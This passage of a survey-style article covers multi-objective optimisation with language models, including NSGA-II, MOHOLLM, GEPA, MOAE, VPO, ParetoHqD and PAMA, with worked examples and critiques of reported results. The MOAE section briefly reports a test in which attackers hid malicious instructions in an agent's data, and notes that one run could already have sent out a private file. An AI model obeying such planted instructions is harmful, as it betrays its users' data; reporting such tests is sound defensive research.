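Crowding distance measures how isolated a candidate is within its front. For each goal, the search sorts the front by score and divides the gap between the candidate's two neighbours by the front's full range of scores on that goal. The crowding distance is the sum of these results over all goals. Candidates at either end of a ranking get an infinite distance so that the search keeps them.

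Suppose the pool contains the three summaries and three more, and there is room for only three:

| Summary | Completeness, brevity | Front | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 0.90, 0.20 | 1 | Infinite |
| Detailed, slightly cut | 0.85, 0.25 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Balanced | 0.50, 0.50 | 1 | 1.86 |
| Brief | 0.20, 0.90 | 1 | Infinite |
| Rough | 0.40, 0.40 | 2 | – |
| Poor | 0.10, 0.30 | 3 | – |

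NSGA-II keeps the original three and drops the slightly cut version because it is close to the detailed one. An equal-weight sum would instead drop the balanced summary, since the other three members of front 1 each total 1.1. That would leave a hypervolume of 0.35, compared with 0.41 for NSGA-II's selection.

A population that is too small can still lose parts of the front. *Mathematical Runtime Analysis for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II (NSGA-II)* (2021) studies a toy problem in which the two goals are to maximize the number of zeros and the number of ones in a string of $n$ bits. Every string is on the front, and there are $n+1$ possible outcomes. The paper proves that NSGA-II never loses an outcome it has found if the population has at least $4(n+1)$ members, because at most four copies of each outcome can have a positive crowding distance.

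Dominance also becomes less useful as goals are added. If 100 candidates have independent random scores on every goal, the expected number that are non-dominated is about 5 with two goals, 14 with three, 44 with five and 94 with ten. With ten goals, nearly every candidate is in front 1, so sorting by front barely narrows the choice. *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II* (2022) proves that the algorithm is inefficient when there are many goals. Some later algorithms select directly by hypervolume, which takes more computation.

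### MOHOLLM

A genetic algorithm usually creates new candidates through random changes and recombination. Schwanke, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Hierarchical Optimization with Large Language Models*, use a language model to create them. Their method, MOHOLLM, searches over lists of numbers instead of texts. In one task, the numbers are the thicknesses of five parts of a car, and the goals are low weight, low risk of injury and little deformation in a frontal crash.

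The simplest approach would be to show the model all earlier designs with their results and ask for better ones. Schwanke and colleagues found that this tends to get stuck, so they restrict where the model may look:

1. **Partition.** Divide the space of designs into boxes. The method splits a box that contains too many evaluated designs at the median of the input that varies most.
2. **Score.** Give each box a score for its contribution to the front and for how poorly the search has explored it.
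3. **Select.** Pick five boxes at random, favouring high scores.
4. **Propose.** Ask the model for five new designs inside each chosen box.
5. **Filter and evaluate.** Have the model predict the results of all 25 designs, choose the four with the highest predicted hypervolume and run the real evaluation on those.

A box's contribution is the hypervolume of the current front minus the hypervolume without that box's designs. If the balanced outcome from the earlier example came from one box, that box would contribute 0.09. If designs in two different boxes both reached (0.5, 0.5), neither box would get credit for it, because removing one box's designs would leave the other's at the same point.

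The full score of box $j$ is

$$A_j = \sigma(\text{contribution}) + \alpha\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(\text{size}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(\text{uncertainty})\right],$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Size is the geometric mean of the box's side lengths. Uncertainty is larger when the contributions of individual designs in the box vary a lot and when the box contains few designs. The weight $\alpha$ falls from 1 to 0.01 during the run, so exploration matters less towards the end. The chance of picking a box is proportional to $e^{A_j}$.

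These scores favor the better boxes only weakly. The contribution lies between 0 and 1, so $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0.50 and 0.73. If two boxes are otherwise equal, one that supplies the entire hypervolume is only 26% more likely to be chosen in a single pick than one that supplies none. Selection is also limited because a run ends with at most about 16 boxes and each round uses five. If the code follows the printed formula, most of the benefit probably comes from making the model search several separate places rather than from choosing the best ones.

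### How well MOHOLLM worked

Schwanke and colleagues tested the method on 15 problems with two to four goals. Twelve were standard mathematical test functions, and three simulated engineering tasks: the frontal crash, a side impact, and penicillin production with goals for yield, time and carbon dioxide emissions. They ran each problem with 10 random seeds, and each run had 50 evaluations, starting with five random designs. The language model was Gemini 2.0 Flash.

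On most problems, MOHOLLM reached a higher hypervolume than the same model prompted with the whole space. On the engineering tasks, the model prompted with the whole space soon stopped improving. MOHOLLM's proposals were also farther from the designs already evaluated, which fits the idea that the boxes prevent repetition.

The model also contributed more than variety. MOHOLLM clearly beat versions that replaced the model's proposals with uniformly random points, whether drawn from the whole space or from inside the chosen boxes. Describing the engineering problem in the prompt usually helped too, so the model probably used what it had learned about cars and fermentation.

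MOHOLLM did not surpass Bayesian optimisation, the usual choice when only a few evaluations are practical. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far and evaluates the design with the largest expected gain in hypervolume. The abstract calls MOHOLLM "on par" with such methods, but the body of the paper reports that those methods still did better on the engineering tasks.

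MOHOLLM beat all the evolutionary algorithms on the engineering tasks and was about average among them on the test functions. A budget of 50 evaluations puts those algorithms at a disadvantage. Schwanke and colleagues ran them with default settings, and if those included the common population size of 100, NSGA-II would have used up its evaluations before it finished creating its first random population.

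Another of their comparisons is hard to believe. They replaced the model's predictions in step 5 with those of a Gaussian process, the statistical model that Bayesian optimisation normally uses. Its predictions for nearly all the goals were far worse than always guessing the average, while Gemini's were fairly accurate. But Bayesian optimisation won on the same tasks, so the Gaussian process in this comparison was probably badly set up.

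Smaller models had trouble staying inside the box they were supposed to search. On the frontal crash task, Llama-3.1-8B placed 49% of its proposals outside the box, against 5% for Gemini. A Gemini run on that task used about 930,000 tokens and cost 11 cents, which is negligible if each evaluation is a laboratory experiment but wasteful if evaluating a design takes a millisecond.

### What the convergence theorem proves

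Schwanke and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited evaluations, MOHOLLM's samples come arbitrarily close to every Pareto-optimal design. The proof has three steps:

1. Take any Pareto-optimal design. The box around it keeps splitting, so it eventually becomes smaller than any distance we choose.
2. The search picks the box around that design infinitely often, because every box always has some chance of selection.
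3. Each time, the model has at least some fixed probability $\eta$ of proposing a point close enough to the design. The chance of missing $K$ times in a row is at most $(1-\eta)^K$, which goes to zero.

The last step requires the model to keep some probability on every part of every box, an assumption the paper gives separately from the theorem's statement. If the model never proposes designs in one corner, the search may never find a Pareto-optimal design there.

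Uniform random sampling over the whole space satisfies the same guarantee, by the same argument about repeated misses, with no boxes, scores or language model. But it can take a very long time to hit a small region. With five inputs, a region that spans a tenth of the range of each takes up 0.00001 of the space, so random sampling needs about 300,000 evaluations for a 95% chance of hitting it. With 50 evaluations, the chance is 0.05%. The theorem guarantees eventual coverage but not speed, and speed is the reason for using a language model.

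The proof also ignores the filter in step 5, which selects only 4 of the 25 proposed designs for evaluation. If the model always underestimated the designs in one part of the front, the filter could reject them every time. Occasionally evaluating a random proposal would close this gap.

### GEPA and fronts over problems

GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) improves the prompts in a system built on language models, using the evolutionary loop from the previous section with prompts in place of programs. A model reads full transcripts of the system's attempts at a few training problems, along with any feedback, and rewrites the parent prompt. If the new prompt does better than its parent on those problems, GEPA tests it on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool.

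GEPA has only one kind of score, but it treats each validation problem as a separate goal. Only prompts with the best score on at least one problem can become parents. GEPA removes any of these that another one dominates, then picks a parent at random from the rest, with probability proportional to the number of problems on which that prompt has the top score.

Suppose three prompts have these scores on three problems:

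| Prompt | Scores | Average | Chance of becoming the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra tips | 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.6 | 2/3 |
| Geometry tips | 0.3, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.5 | 1/3 |
| General advice | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

A greedy search would always revise the general advice. GEPA chooses parents only from the candidates that score highest on at least one problem, so it revises the two specialised prompts, which may contain lessons worth developing. It never revises the general advice, even though no other prompt dominates it, so its pool of parents can leave out part of the Pareto front. The same rule would exclude the balanced summary. This matters less with hundreds of problems and many ties, since a good general prompt will probably score highest on some problems.

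Agrawal and colleagues compared ways of choosing the parent while keeping the rest of the system fixed. The model was Qwen3 8B, and the tasks covered questions that need several documents (HotpotQA), precise instructions (IFBench), fact checking (HoVer) and protecting private information (PUPA):

| Choice of parent | HotpotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 42.3 | 36.9 | 35.3 | 80.8 | 48.8 |
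| Always the best prompt | 58.3 | 30.4 | 45.3 | 85.5 | 54.9 |
| Beam of the best four | 57.3 | 36.4 | 41.0 | 81.1 | 54.0 |
| GEPA | 62.3 | 38.6 | 52.3 | 91.9 | 61.3 |

GEPA gained 12.4 points on average, about twice as much as a greedy search that always revised the best prompt. In one run that Agrawal and colleagues plotted, the greedy search found a better prompt straight away, then used the rest of its budget on failed attempts to improve it. Keeping the four prompts with the highest average scores didn't help, perhaps because all four can have the same strengths.

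This is good evidence that an archive helps a search avoid getting stuck, but not that it helps with conflicting goals, because GEPA returns only the prompt with the highest average score. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) also points out that the method relies on validation gains carrying over to new problems. If they don't, the archive only gives the search more ways to overfit.

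### An archive of agent runs

*MOAE* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies an archive to distinct goals. Its system tries to improve an agent's performance on one request at a time. It scores each complete run on task performance, the quality of the steps (such as whether tool calls were valid) and safety risk (whether untrusted text from tools influenced the agent).

The search has a budget of seven runs. After an ordinary first run, it goes through two rounds. In each round, it takes the archive's best run for each of the three goals, and a model uses the evaluator's criticism to write new instructions for the agent, which then starts again. After all seven runs, a selection rule excludes any that are worse than the first on task performance or safety, then returns the one with the best steps.

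The main experiment used 180 travel-planning requests. Each cell gives the task score, where higher is better, and then the risk, where lower is better:

| Method | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 0.493, 0.533 | 0.748, 0.304 | 0.631, 0.275 |
| Equal-weight sum | 0.546, 0.391 | 0.792, 0.207 | 0.643, 0.280 |
| Best-of-7 | 0.557, 0.369 | 0.816, 0.280 | 0.705, 0.244 |
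| MOAE, standard choice | 0.585, 0.400 | 0.844, 0.208 | 0.726, 0.179 |
| MOAE, highest task score | 0.668, 0.499 | 0.871, 0.247 | 0.750, 0.263 |
| MOAE, lowest risk | 0.497, 0.129 | 0.650, 0.063 | 0.538, 0.022 |

MOAE's standard choice dominates best-of-7 on these two goals for Gemma and DeepSeek. For Qwen, it has a better task score but more risk. The equal-weight search has a lower task score than best-of-7 with all three models. However, it differs from MOAE in more than the weights, because it accepts a new run only if the run's total beats its parent's.

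The last two rows show the advantage of postponing the decision. With Qwen, the same seven runs per request offer either a high task score or a quarter of the original risk, without another search. But best-of-7 also produces seven runs to choose from, and the table doesn't include the extremes of those runs. Jiang and colleagues made a better comparison with Gemma by measuring the gain in hypervolume over the first run. The gain was 0.52 for MOAE and 0.43 for the best alternative, though they caution that several confidence intervals in this analysis overlap.

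They also tested the system with parts removed. Without the archive, the gain in task score fell only from 0.096 to 0.087, while the reduction in risk fell from 0.096 to 0.079. Without the rewritten instructions, the gain in task score fell to 0.044. The archive therefore seems to help, but learning from earlier failures matters more. Without the archive, the search sometimes ended with more non-dominated runs but a lower hypervolume, so the number of runs on a front is a poor measure of its quality.

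In a second test, attackers hid malicious instructions in the agent's data. With Qwen, 6 of 64 attacks succeeded against a single run, 5 against best-of-7 and none against MOAE. Like the search over shopping actions described earlier, this protection only works in a simulation. If one of the seven runs has already sent out a private file, choosing a different run can't undo that.

Jiang and colleagues note that the results can be only as good as the evaluators. An archive can be more sensitive to scoring errors than a weighted sum. Suppose a scorer mistakenly gives a summary (0.95, 0.10) when its true completeness is 0.5. No other summary scores higher on completeness, so none dominates it and it stays in the archive. Its equal-weight sum is 1.05, below the 1.10 of the detailed and brief summaries, so a search using that sum would reject it. With more goals, a candidate has more chances to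 survive because of one mistakenly high score.

### Programs with several goals

Evolutionary coding agents can use the same methods, and a common second goal is to keep the code simple. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to write programs that predict how people and language models play repeated rock-paper-scissors. Searching for accuracy alone could add special cases until the program was too complicated to understand, so they scored each program on its predictions for games it hadn't been fitted to and on an estimate of how hard its code is to understand.

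The search produced a front of programs, from short, rough ones to longer, more accurate ones. For each kind of player, the researchers then studied the simplest of the best-predicting programs. The program for Gemini 2.5 Pro kept a more elaborate model of its opponent than the program for humans did. A program can predict moves well without working the way the player does, but a short one at least gives researchers a hypothesis they can read and test.

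A search can also aim to lower running costs. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes SkillMOO, which searches for sets of written skills that give a coding agent a high pass rate at low cost and in little time. Removing or replacing skills sometimes worked better than adding more, and there would be less reason to try those changes if pass rate were the only goal.

*HEMO* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses Pareto fronts at two levels, one for solutions and one for code. A model writes small pieces of code that modify candidate solutions to problems with several goals, such as planning delivery routes. NSGA-II or a simpler algorithm uses each piece of code to find a front of solutions. The code is scored on the hypervolume of that front and on how long it takes to run. HEMO also has the model revise the procedure that directs the search for code, including how it chooses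 parents and which past results it looks up.

A revised procedure replaces the current one unless the current one dominates it, the same rule that let the summary search go backwards. Zhu and colleagues also keep an archive of the non-dominated procedures, so a good one isn't lost when it is replaced. They report strong results on eight problems.

However, their way of scoring a procedure can penalize it for finding an extra option, because it averages the hypervolume and the running time of all the code in the procedure's final archive. Suppose the archive contains one piece of code with a hypervolume of 0.8 that takes 10 seconds and another with 0.6 that takes 1 second. The averages are 0.70 and 5.5 seconds. If the procedure also finds one with 0.61 that takes 9 seconds, it joins the archive because nothing dominates it. The averages then become 0.67 and 6.7 seconds, which are both worse.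 Measuring the hypervolume of the archive itself, with quality and speed as the two goals, would avoid this, because adding a candidate can never lower it.

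## Can a model be trained to produce the trade-offs between goals itself?

In the previous section, the model only proposed candidates, and the search balanced the goals. Training can change which candidates the model proposes. Ordinary post-training often makes a model's outputs less varied, so the range of trade-offs a trained model produces depends on whether training rewards single answers or sets of answers.

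### Three training routes

Suppose each answer $y$ to a prompt gets a list of scores $r(y)$, one per goal. A weighting $w$ gives each goal a share of the total, and the weighted score is $w \cdot r(y) = \sum_i w_i r_i(y)$.

The standard method sets a fixed weight for each goal before training and rewards each answer by its weighted score. Like any single score, this reward does nothing to preserve alternatives. Getting a different trade-off between the goals requires training another model.

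Another approach is to train a model with the weighting of the goals in its prompt and reward its answers according to that weighting. *One Model for All* (2026) aims to get a range of compromises from one training run this way. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes two related methods that train one model per goal and combine the models afterwards. Rewarded Soups averages the models' parameters in proportion to the weights, and MOD averages their next-token probabilities. All three methods require the user to choose a weighting before seeing the answers.

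Some evidence suggests that models can follow changes in the weighting between goals. *MATO* (2026) shifted the weight between helpfulness and humour in steps of 0.2. Three trained methods, including Rewards-in-Context (which trains a model with target scores in its prompts), produced smooth, well-spread trade-offs. However, their overall quality was generally lower than that of methods that need no training.

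The remaining approach is to reward a set of answers for covering many weightings of the goals. Best-of-k training is a partial step towards this, because it rewards the model for the best of k independent draws, as in *The Best of N Worlds*, but still uses one weighting. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) motivates this training by noting that benchmarks often count a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, while most training rewards single attempts.

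Best-of-k training can make single attempts worse. A small increase in a problem's success probability $p$ raises pass@k by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ times as much. With $k = 4$, that factor is 3.9 at $p = 0.01$ and 0.004 at $p = 0.9$, so training concentrates on hard problems. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that changes that raise pass@k can conflict with those that raise pass@1, for example when learning to solve hard problems makes the model worse at easy ones.

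### How Vector Policy Optimization works

Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Policy Optimization*, reward whole sets. Their method, VPO, needs a task whose reward splits into several scores. For a program, these can be the results of the individual unit tests. Training on one prompt works as follows:

1. Ask the model for three answers in a single response, so that it can make each one different from those before it.
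2. Score every answer on every goal.
3. Draw 100 random weightings, with all possible weightings equally likely.
4. For each weighting, take the highest weighted score among the three answers.
5. Average these 100 scores to get the reward for the whole response.
6. Do this for eight responses, using the same 100 weightings, and apply GRPO to the group.

In symbols, the reward for a set $S$ estimates

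$$R(S) = \mathbb{E}_w\left[\max_{y \in S} w \cdot r(y)\right].$$

Suppose there are two goals, with weight $w$ on the first and $1-w$ on the second. Two specialist answers score (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a generalist answer scores (0.6, 0.6).

| Set | Best weighted score | Average over $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| Two generalists | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| One specialist and the generalist | The larger of $w$ and 0.6 | 0.68 |
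| Both specialists | The larger of $w$ and $1-w$ | 0.75 |
| Both specialists and the generalist | The largest of $w$, $1-w$ and 0.6 | 0.76 |

Training with equal weights would favour the generalist, which scores 0.6 against 0.5 for each specialist. If there is room for only two answers, the set reward favours the two specialists. A user who does want equal weights is then worse off, because the best answer in that set scores 0.5 instead of the generalist's 0.6.

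Random weightings don't help a model that gives one answer at a time. An answer's average score over all weightings equals its score under the average weighting, which here is equal weights, so training again favours the generalist. Asking for several answers under a fixed weighting isn't enough either, because three near-copies of the best answer score as well as any other set.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that, if the set has room for every answer that is uniquely best under some weighting of the goals, the reward is highest only when the set includes them all. If there isn't enough room, every highest-reward set consists of distinct answers. The theorem describes the highest-reward sets for a prompt but doesn't show that training will find them.

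The reward also stops favouring variety once the model finds a perfect answer. A program that passes every test has the highest possible score under every weighting, so the other two programs add nothing. Before that point, variety raises the reward. Suppose there are four tests and two programs each pass two of them. The set earns 0.69 if the programs pass different tests and 0.50 if they pass the same ones. On coding tasks, VPO therefore mainly encourages the model to try different partial solutions.

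VPO gives all three answers in a response the same credit. A response with both specialists and a useless third answer still earns 0.75, so training reinforces the useless answer along with the others. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a concurrent paper, starts from uncertainty about which reward function is right. According to Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, its method, ROSA, also rewards sets of answers by their expected value over many possible rewards, and the VPO reward is a special case. But ROSA draws the answers independently and gives each one its own credit.

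### Answers that linear weightings miss

Suppose the generalist scored (0.49, 0.49) instead. It is still Pareto-optimal, because neither specialist dominates it. But its weighted score is 0.49 under every weighting, while the better specialist scores at least 0.5. Adding it to the two specialists leaves the set reward at 0.75, so VPO gives the model no extra reward for including it. Fixed weightings and weightings in the prompt miss such outputs for the same reason, as they did the balanced summary in the previous section.

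The rule from the previous section that minimises the largest shortfall, known as the Tchebycheff formula, can still find such answers.

*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) compared the approaches in a small reinforcement learning environment with such a gap in its front. Linear weightings found mainly the two extremes. The Tchebycheff formula found several more solutions, but not the whole front. A method that tracks non-dominated outcomes directly found most of the front. Linear weightings still reached 97% of the true front's hypervolume, so a high hypervolume doesn't guarantee that the middle of the front is covered.

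The gap matters only if the goals conflict and someone wants the missing compromise. *Harmony Harness* (2026), which uses the Tchebycheff formula to evolve the software around an agent, reports that on one benchmark a single design ended up best on both goals. If the final answer is selected with a linear weighting, as in VPO's experiments, the answers that linear weightings miss are never needed.

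### Results on four tasks

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on four tasks:

- MuSiQue, the set of multi-document questions mentioned earlier, has scores for each correct citation and for the final answer.
- Maze asks for a route through a grid with gold, diamonds and lava. The step limit prevents any route from reaching both the gold corner and the diamond corner.
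- EUREQA asks the model to identify five people or things linked in a chain, with one score for each.
- ToolRL asks for calls to software tools, with scores for the format, the tool names and the arguments.

The table shows best@30 under the fixed weighting that ordinary GRPO used in training. VPO's 30 answers came from ten responses with three answers each.

| Training | MuSiQue | Maze | EUREQA | ToolRL |
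|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.423 | 0.714 | 0.153 | 0.123 |
| GRPO | 0.728 | 0.432 | 0.236 | 0.925 |
| GRPO with random weightings | 0.728 | 0.432 | 0.237 | 0.907 |
| Best of k | 0.802 | 0.577 | 0.237 | 0.954 |
| Three answers, fixed weighting | 0.633 | 0.436 | 0.267 | 0.905 |
| VPO | 0.832 | 0.593 | 0.279 | 0.952 |

VPO beat GRPO on all four tasks, even though the test used GRPO's training objective. As expected from the argument about averages, random weightings alone made no difference on three tasks and did slightly worse on ToolRL. Asking for three answers under a fixed weighting did worse than GRPO on MuSiQue and ToolRL, but accounted for most of VPO's gain on EUREQA.

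VPO's advantage over best-of-k training is less certain. It is 0.030 on MuSiQue and 0.016 on Maze, and the two methods practically tie on ToolRL. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues trained each method only once per task for this table. In follow-up experiments on MuSiQue, two more VPO runs with the same settings scored 0.847 and 0.860, and another GRPO run scored 0.767. Repeated runs can therefore differ by as much as VPO and best-of-k training do here, but VPO's lead over GRPO is clearly larger than that.

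VPO also needs a fairly large pool of answers to outperform the other methods. With three answers picked at random from the 30, it didn't lead on any of the four tasks. On MuSiQue, it scored 0.742 against 0.757 for best-of-k training. This test is slightly unfair to VPO, because picking at random separates the three answers that the model wrote to complement each other. When the researchers kept each response's answers together, VPO led on Maze with two or more answers.

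### Where the gain comes from

On MuSiQue, the researchers counted the different lists of scores among the 30 answers to each question. They called an answer competent if it earned at least half of the maximum weighted score.

| Training | Different outcomes | Competent ones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.04 | 0.88 |
| GRPO | 1.33 | 1.09 |
| VPO | 3.33 | 2.44 |

After GRPO training, the 30 answers to a question usually all had the same outcome. The untrained model's answers varied the most, but the variation was mostly among poor ones. VPO kept most of that variety while making far more of the answers competent, which is what best-of-N needs.

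Raising the GRPO model's temperature from 0.7 to 1.5 didn't produce the same effect. Its best@30 on MuSiQue improved from 0.767 to 0.788, but VPO improved by about as much. On EUREQA, the higher temperature reduced VPO's lead from 0.034 to 0.014, which is within the margin of error.

VPO scores three answers per response, so the researchers also trained GRPO on MuSiQue with three times as many responses. GRPO's best@3 rose from 0.741 to 0.763, compared with 0.779 for VPO. VPO's lead is small given that each result comes from a single training run, but this version of GRPO used roughly three times the computation.

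The number of random weightings per prompt hardly matters as long as there are a few. Best@30 on MuSiQue was about 0.86 with 4, 16 or 100 weightings, but only 0.688 with one, because a single weighting made the reward so noisy.

The researchers also trained a model on Maze with the weighting in its prompt. It scored 0.205 whether they gave it the test weighting or random ones, and whether they drew three answers or six. It had collapsed to one kind of answer and ignored the weighting. This is weak evidence against the approach in general. The model scored much lower than ordinary GRPO, which got 0.432, so this training run probably went wrong, and the trained methods in *MATO* did respond to changes in the weights.

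### Evolutionary search on hard programs

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues also tried a more demanding search. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on programming problems, once with GRPO and once with VPO. They then used OpenEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system similar to AlphaEvolve, on 32 very hard LiveCodeBench problems that neither model had solved in 30 attempts. Each of the 200 rounds produced three programs, and later rounds had access to the number of tests the earlier programs had passed.

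The search kept finding new solutions throughout the 200 rounds with the VPO model but stalled early with the GRPO model. The VPO model also started from better partial solutions. In a separate evaluation on the same problems, the best of its 30 programs passed 44% of the tests on average, compared with 26% for the GRPO model.

This is the strongest evidence that training for varied trade-offs can help a search, but it is only one comparison between two training runs. The researchers selected the 50 hardest problems but reported results only for the 32 on which both searches finished, and the other 18 could have changed the result. They also didn't test a model trained on the best of k, which was VPO's closest competitor elsewhere. Some of the advantage may come from writing three programs in one response, since joint calls gave better programs in the TurboEvolve experiment even without special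 training.

### Where VPO did worse

If the user sees only one answer, VPO is a poor choice. On LiveCodeBench, GRPO solved more problems on the first attempt, and VPO overtook it only with more attempts. In the temperature experiment on MuSiQue, a single answer scored 0.735 with GRPO and 0.663 with VPO. Some of VPO's answers are good only under unusual weightings, so one picked at random is likely to score lower.

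Nor does it help when the goals nearly coincide. On UltraFeedback, a set of general chatbot prompts, a reward model rated overall quality, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Among the VPO model's answers, the average correlation between these ratings was 0.95, so one answer tended to be best on all of them. The overall-quality scores were:

| Training | One answer | Best of 10 | Best of 50 |
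|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.700 | 0.730 | 0.741 |
| GRPO | 0.741 | 0.768 | 0.779 |
| VPO | 0.700 | 0.763 | 0.776 |

VPO needed many answers to catch up with GRPO, and its first answer was no better than the untrained model's. However, correlation alone doesn't predict when VPO will fail, because VPO still beat GRPO on ToolRL, where the correlation was 0.86 after VPO training.

The result on Maze is the most awkward for the claim that VPO prepares models for search. With enough draws, the untrained model beat every trained version:

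| Training | Best of 3 | Best of 10 | Best of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.341 | 0.596 | 0.714 |
| GRPO | 0.432 | 0.432 | 0.432 |
| VPO | 0.512 | 0.591 | 0.593 |

A route that reaches the exit, avoids the lava and collects all the gold but no diamonds scores 0.75. The best of 30 noisy routes from the untrained model scored close to that on average. With only a few draws, VPO's best routes scored much higher than the untrained model's, but drawing more than about ten hardly improved the result. Training apparently removed some of the best routes along with many bad ones.

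The paper's measure of diversity, the average distance between the scores of two answers, doesn't reveal this loss. It was higher for VPO (1.01) than for the untrained model (0.91). But every route that fails to reach the exit scores zero on all goals, so a mixture of successes and failures looks diverse even if all the successes are alike. Best@k at large k is a better test, and the comparison should include the untrained model. On the other three tasks, the untrained model remained far behind at 30 draws.

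### Training on data near the front

Other methods use the Pareto front itself during training. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ParetoHqD*, fine-tune a separate copy of a model for each of 11 weightings. They pick the training examples by their position relative to the front:

1. Score the responses in an existing dataset on each goal.
2. Sort the responses into fronts, as NSGA-II does, and keep as many of the first fronts as it takes to get enough examples.
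3. For each weighting, draw a line from the best value on every goal towards a compromise point that the weighting determines.
4. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the 100 responses closest to that line.
5. Generate new responses with a few of these copies, select from them in the same way, and fine-tune each copy again on 50 of them.

This avoids the gap that linear weightings leave. For the three summaries in the previous section, the line for equal weights runs from (0.9, 0.9) towards (0.55, 0.55), and the balanced summary at (0.5, 0.5) lies on it. Gu and colleagues built a dataset with such a gap in its front and found that selecting examples by weighted sums took none from that region, while their method took some.

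The experiments tested the method on Llama-2 7B, a 2023 model, with helpfulness and harmlessness as the goals. A response counted as collapsed if it had fewer than five words or repeated a phrase more than three times.

| Method | Hypervolume | Collapsed responses | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a weighted sum | 0.378 | 35% | 2,273 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.633 | 42% | 132 |
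| ParetoHqD | 0.753 | 7% | 56 |

The comparison with reinforcement learning is uneven because reinforcement learning was run with only five weightings, and fewer points on the front usually mean a lower hypervolume. Gu and colleagues attribute the collapsed responses to linear weightings, which can mix examples of conflicting styles. But their control experiment suggests that the cause was the amount and quality of the data. When they used a weighted sum to pick an equally small set of top examples, the collapse rate was 6.7%, against 6.1% for the first stage of ParetoHqD. Choosing examples near the line mainly improved the spread of trade-offs.

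The user still has to pick a weighting in advance, and a developer has to store 11 models. Each model also produces single responses, so nothing encourages samples for the same weighting to differ from each other.

### One compromise without choosing weights

*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) introduces PAMA, a method that adjusts the weights on the goals during training, so no one has to choose a weighting. However, it produces only one compromise between the goals. PAMA builds on an older technique that computes how each goal would change the model's parameters and looks for a combined change that improves every goal. This requires a great deal of computation for a model with billions of parameters.

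PAMA replaces them with a calculation on advantages. A response's advantage on a goal is how much better it did on that goal than expected. PAMA sets negative advantages to zero and chooses the weights that make the combined advantage as small as possible. For a single response, the combined advantage is its smallest advantage. A response with advantages of 0.8 and 0.3 counts as 0.3, and one with 0.8 and −0.2 counts as zero. The model therefore learns only from responses that did better than expected on every goal.

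He and Maghsudi prove that, under certain assumptions, training converges to a Pareto stationary point, where no small change to the model improves all goals at once. This is weaker than Pareto optimality, because a larger change might still improve every goal. *SURF* (2026) notes that older, gradient-based methods typically return one such point per run, not a set that covers the Pareto front.

The experiments used three models, from GPT-2 with 125 million parameters to Llama-2 7B. Each experiment combined a reward for longer text with one for positive sentiment, humour or harmlessness. On the training curves, PAMA generally did better than a fixed weighted sum and an approximate version of the older technique. With the smallest model, PAMA ended well ahead of the weighted sum on both goals. A model that is better on both goals also has a higher weighted sum, whatever the weights, so the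 weighted-sum training had failed to maximise its own objective. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how stable the training was than of how well each method balances goals. The goals may also hardly conflict, since a film review can easily be both long and positive.

### Writing out a whole front

A model can be trained to write out the Pareto front directly. *Large Language Models as Amortized Pareto-Front Generators for Constrained Bi-Objective Convex Optimization* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for numerical problems with two goals. "Amortized" means that the computation goes into training, so each new problem needs only a quick pass through the model instead of a fresh search.

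The DIPS method fine-tunes Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on problems that a conventional solver has already solved. The model reads a problem and writes 20 solutions in order from one end of the front to the other. Each solution is a list of 10 to 20 numbers. Training first teaches the model the format, then rewards numbers that are roughly right, and finally rewards precise ones. Without the last two stages, the model failed almost completely on two of the five families of problems.

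The generated fronts reached 95% to 98% of the hypervolume of the solver's fronts, in 0.16 seconds per problem. Merging the results of four passes raised the share to between 96% and nearly 100%, in about half a second. Conventional optimisers given the same half second did slightly better on four of the five families, although a few more of their solutions broke the constraints.

DIPS did far better than general-purpose language models, which reached at most about 61% of the hypervolume with direct prompting. But the DIPS prompts included the best solution for each goal on its own, while the general-purpose models got a single valid solution as an example. The best solutions mark both ends of the front, and someone has to compute them first.

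The problems are also convex, so weighted sums can already find the trade-offs between the two extremes. DIPS does not yet handle problems with the kind of gap that kept weighted sums from finding the balanced summary.
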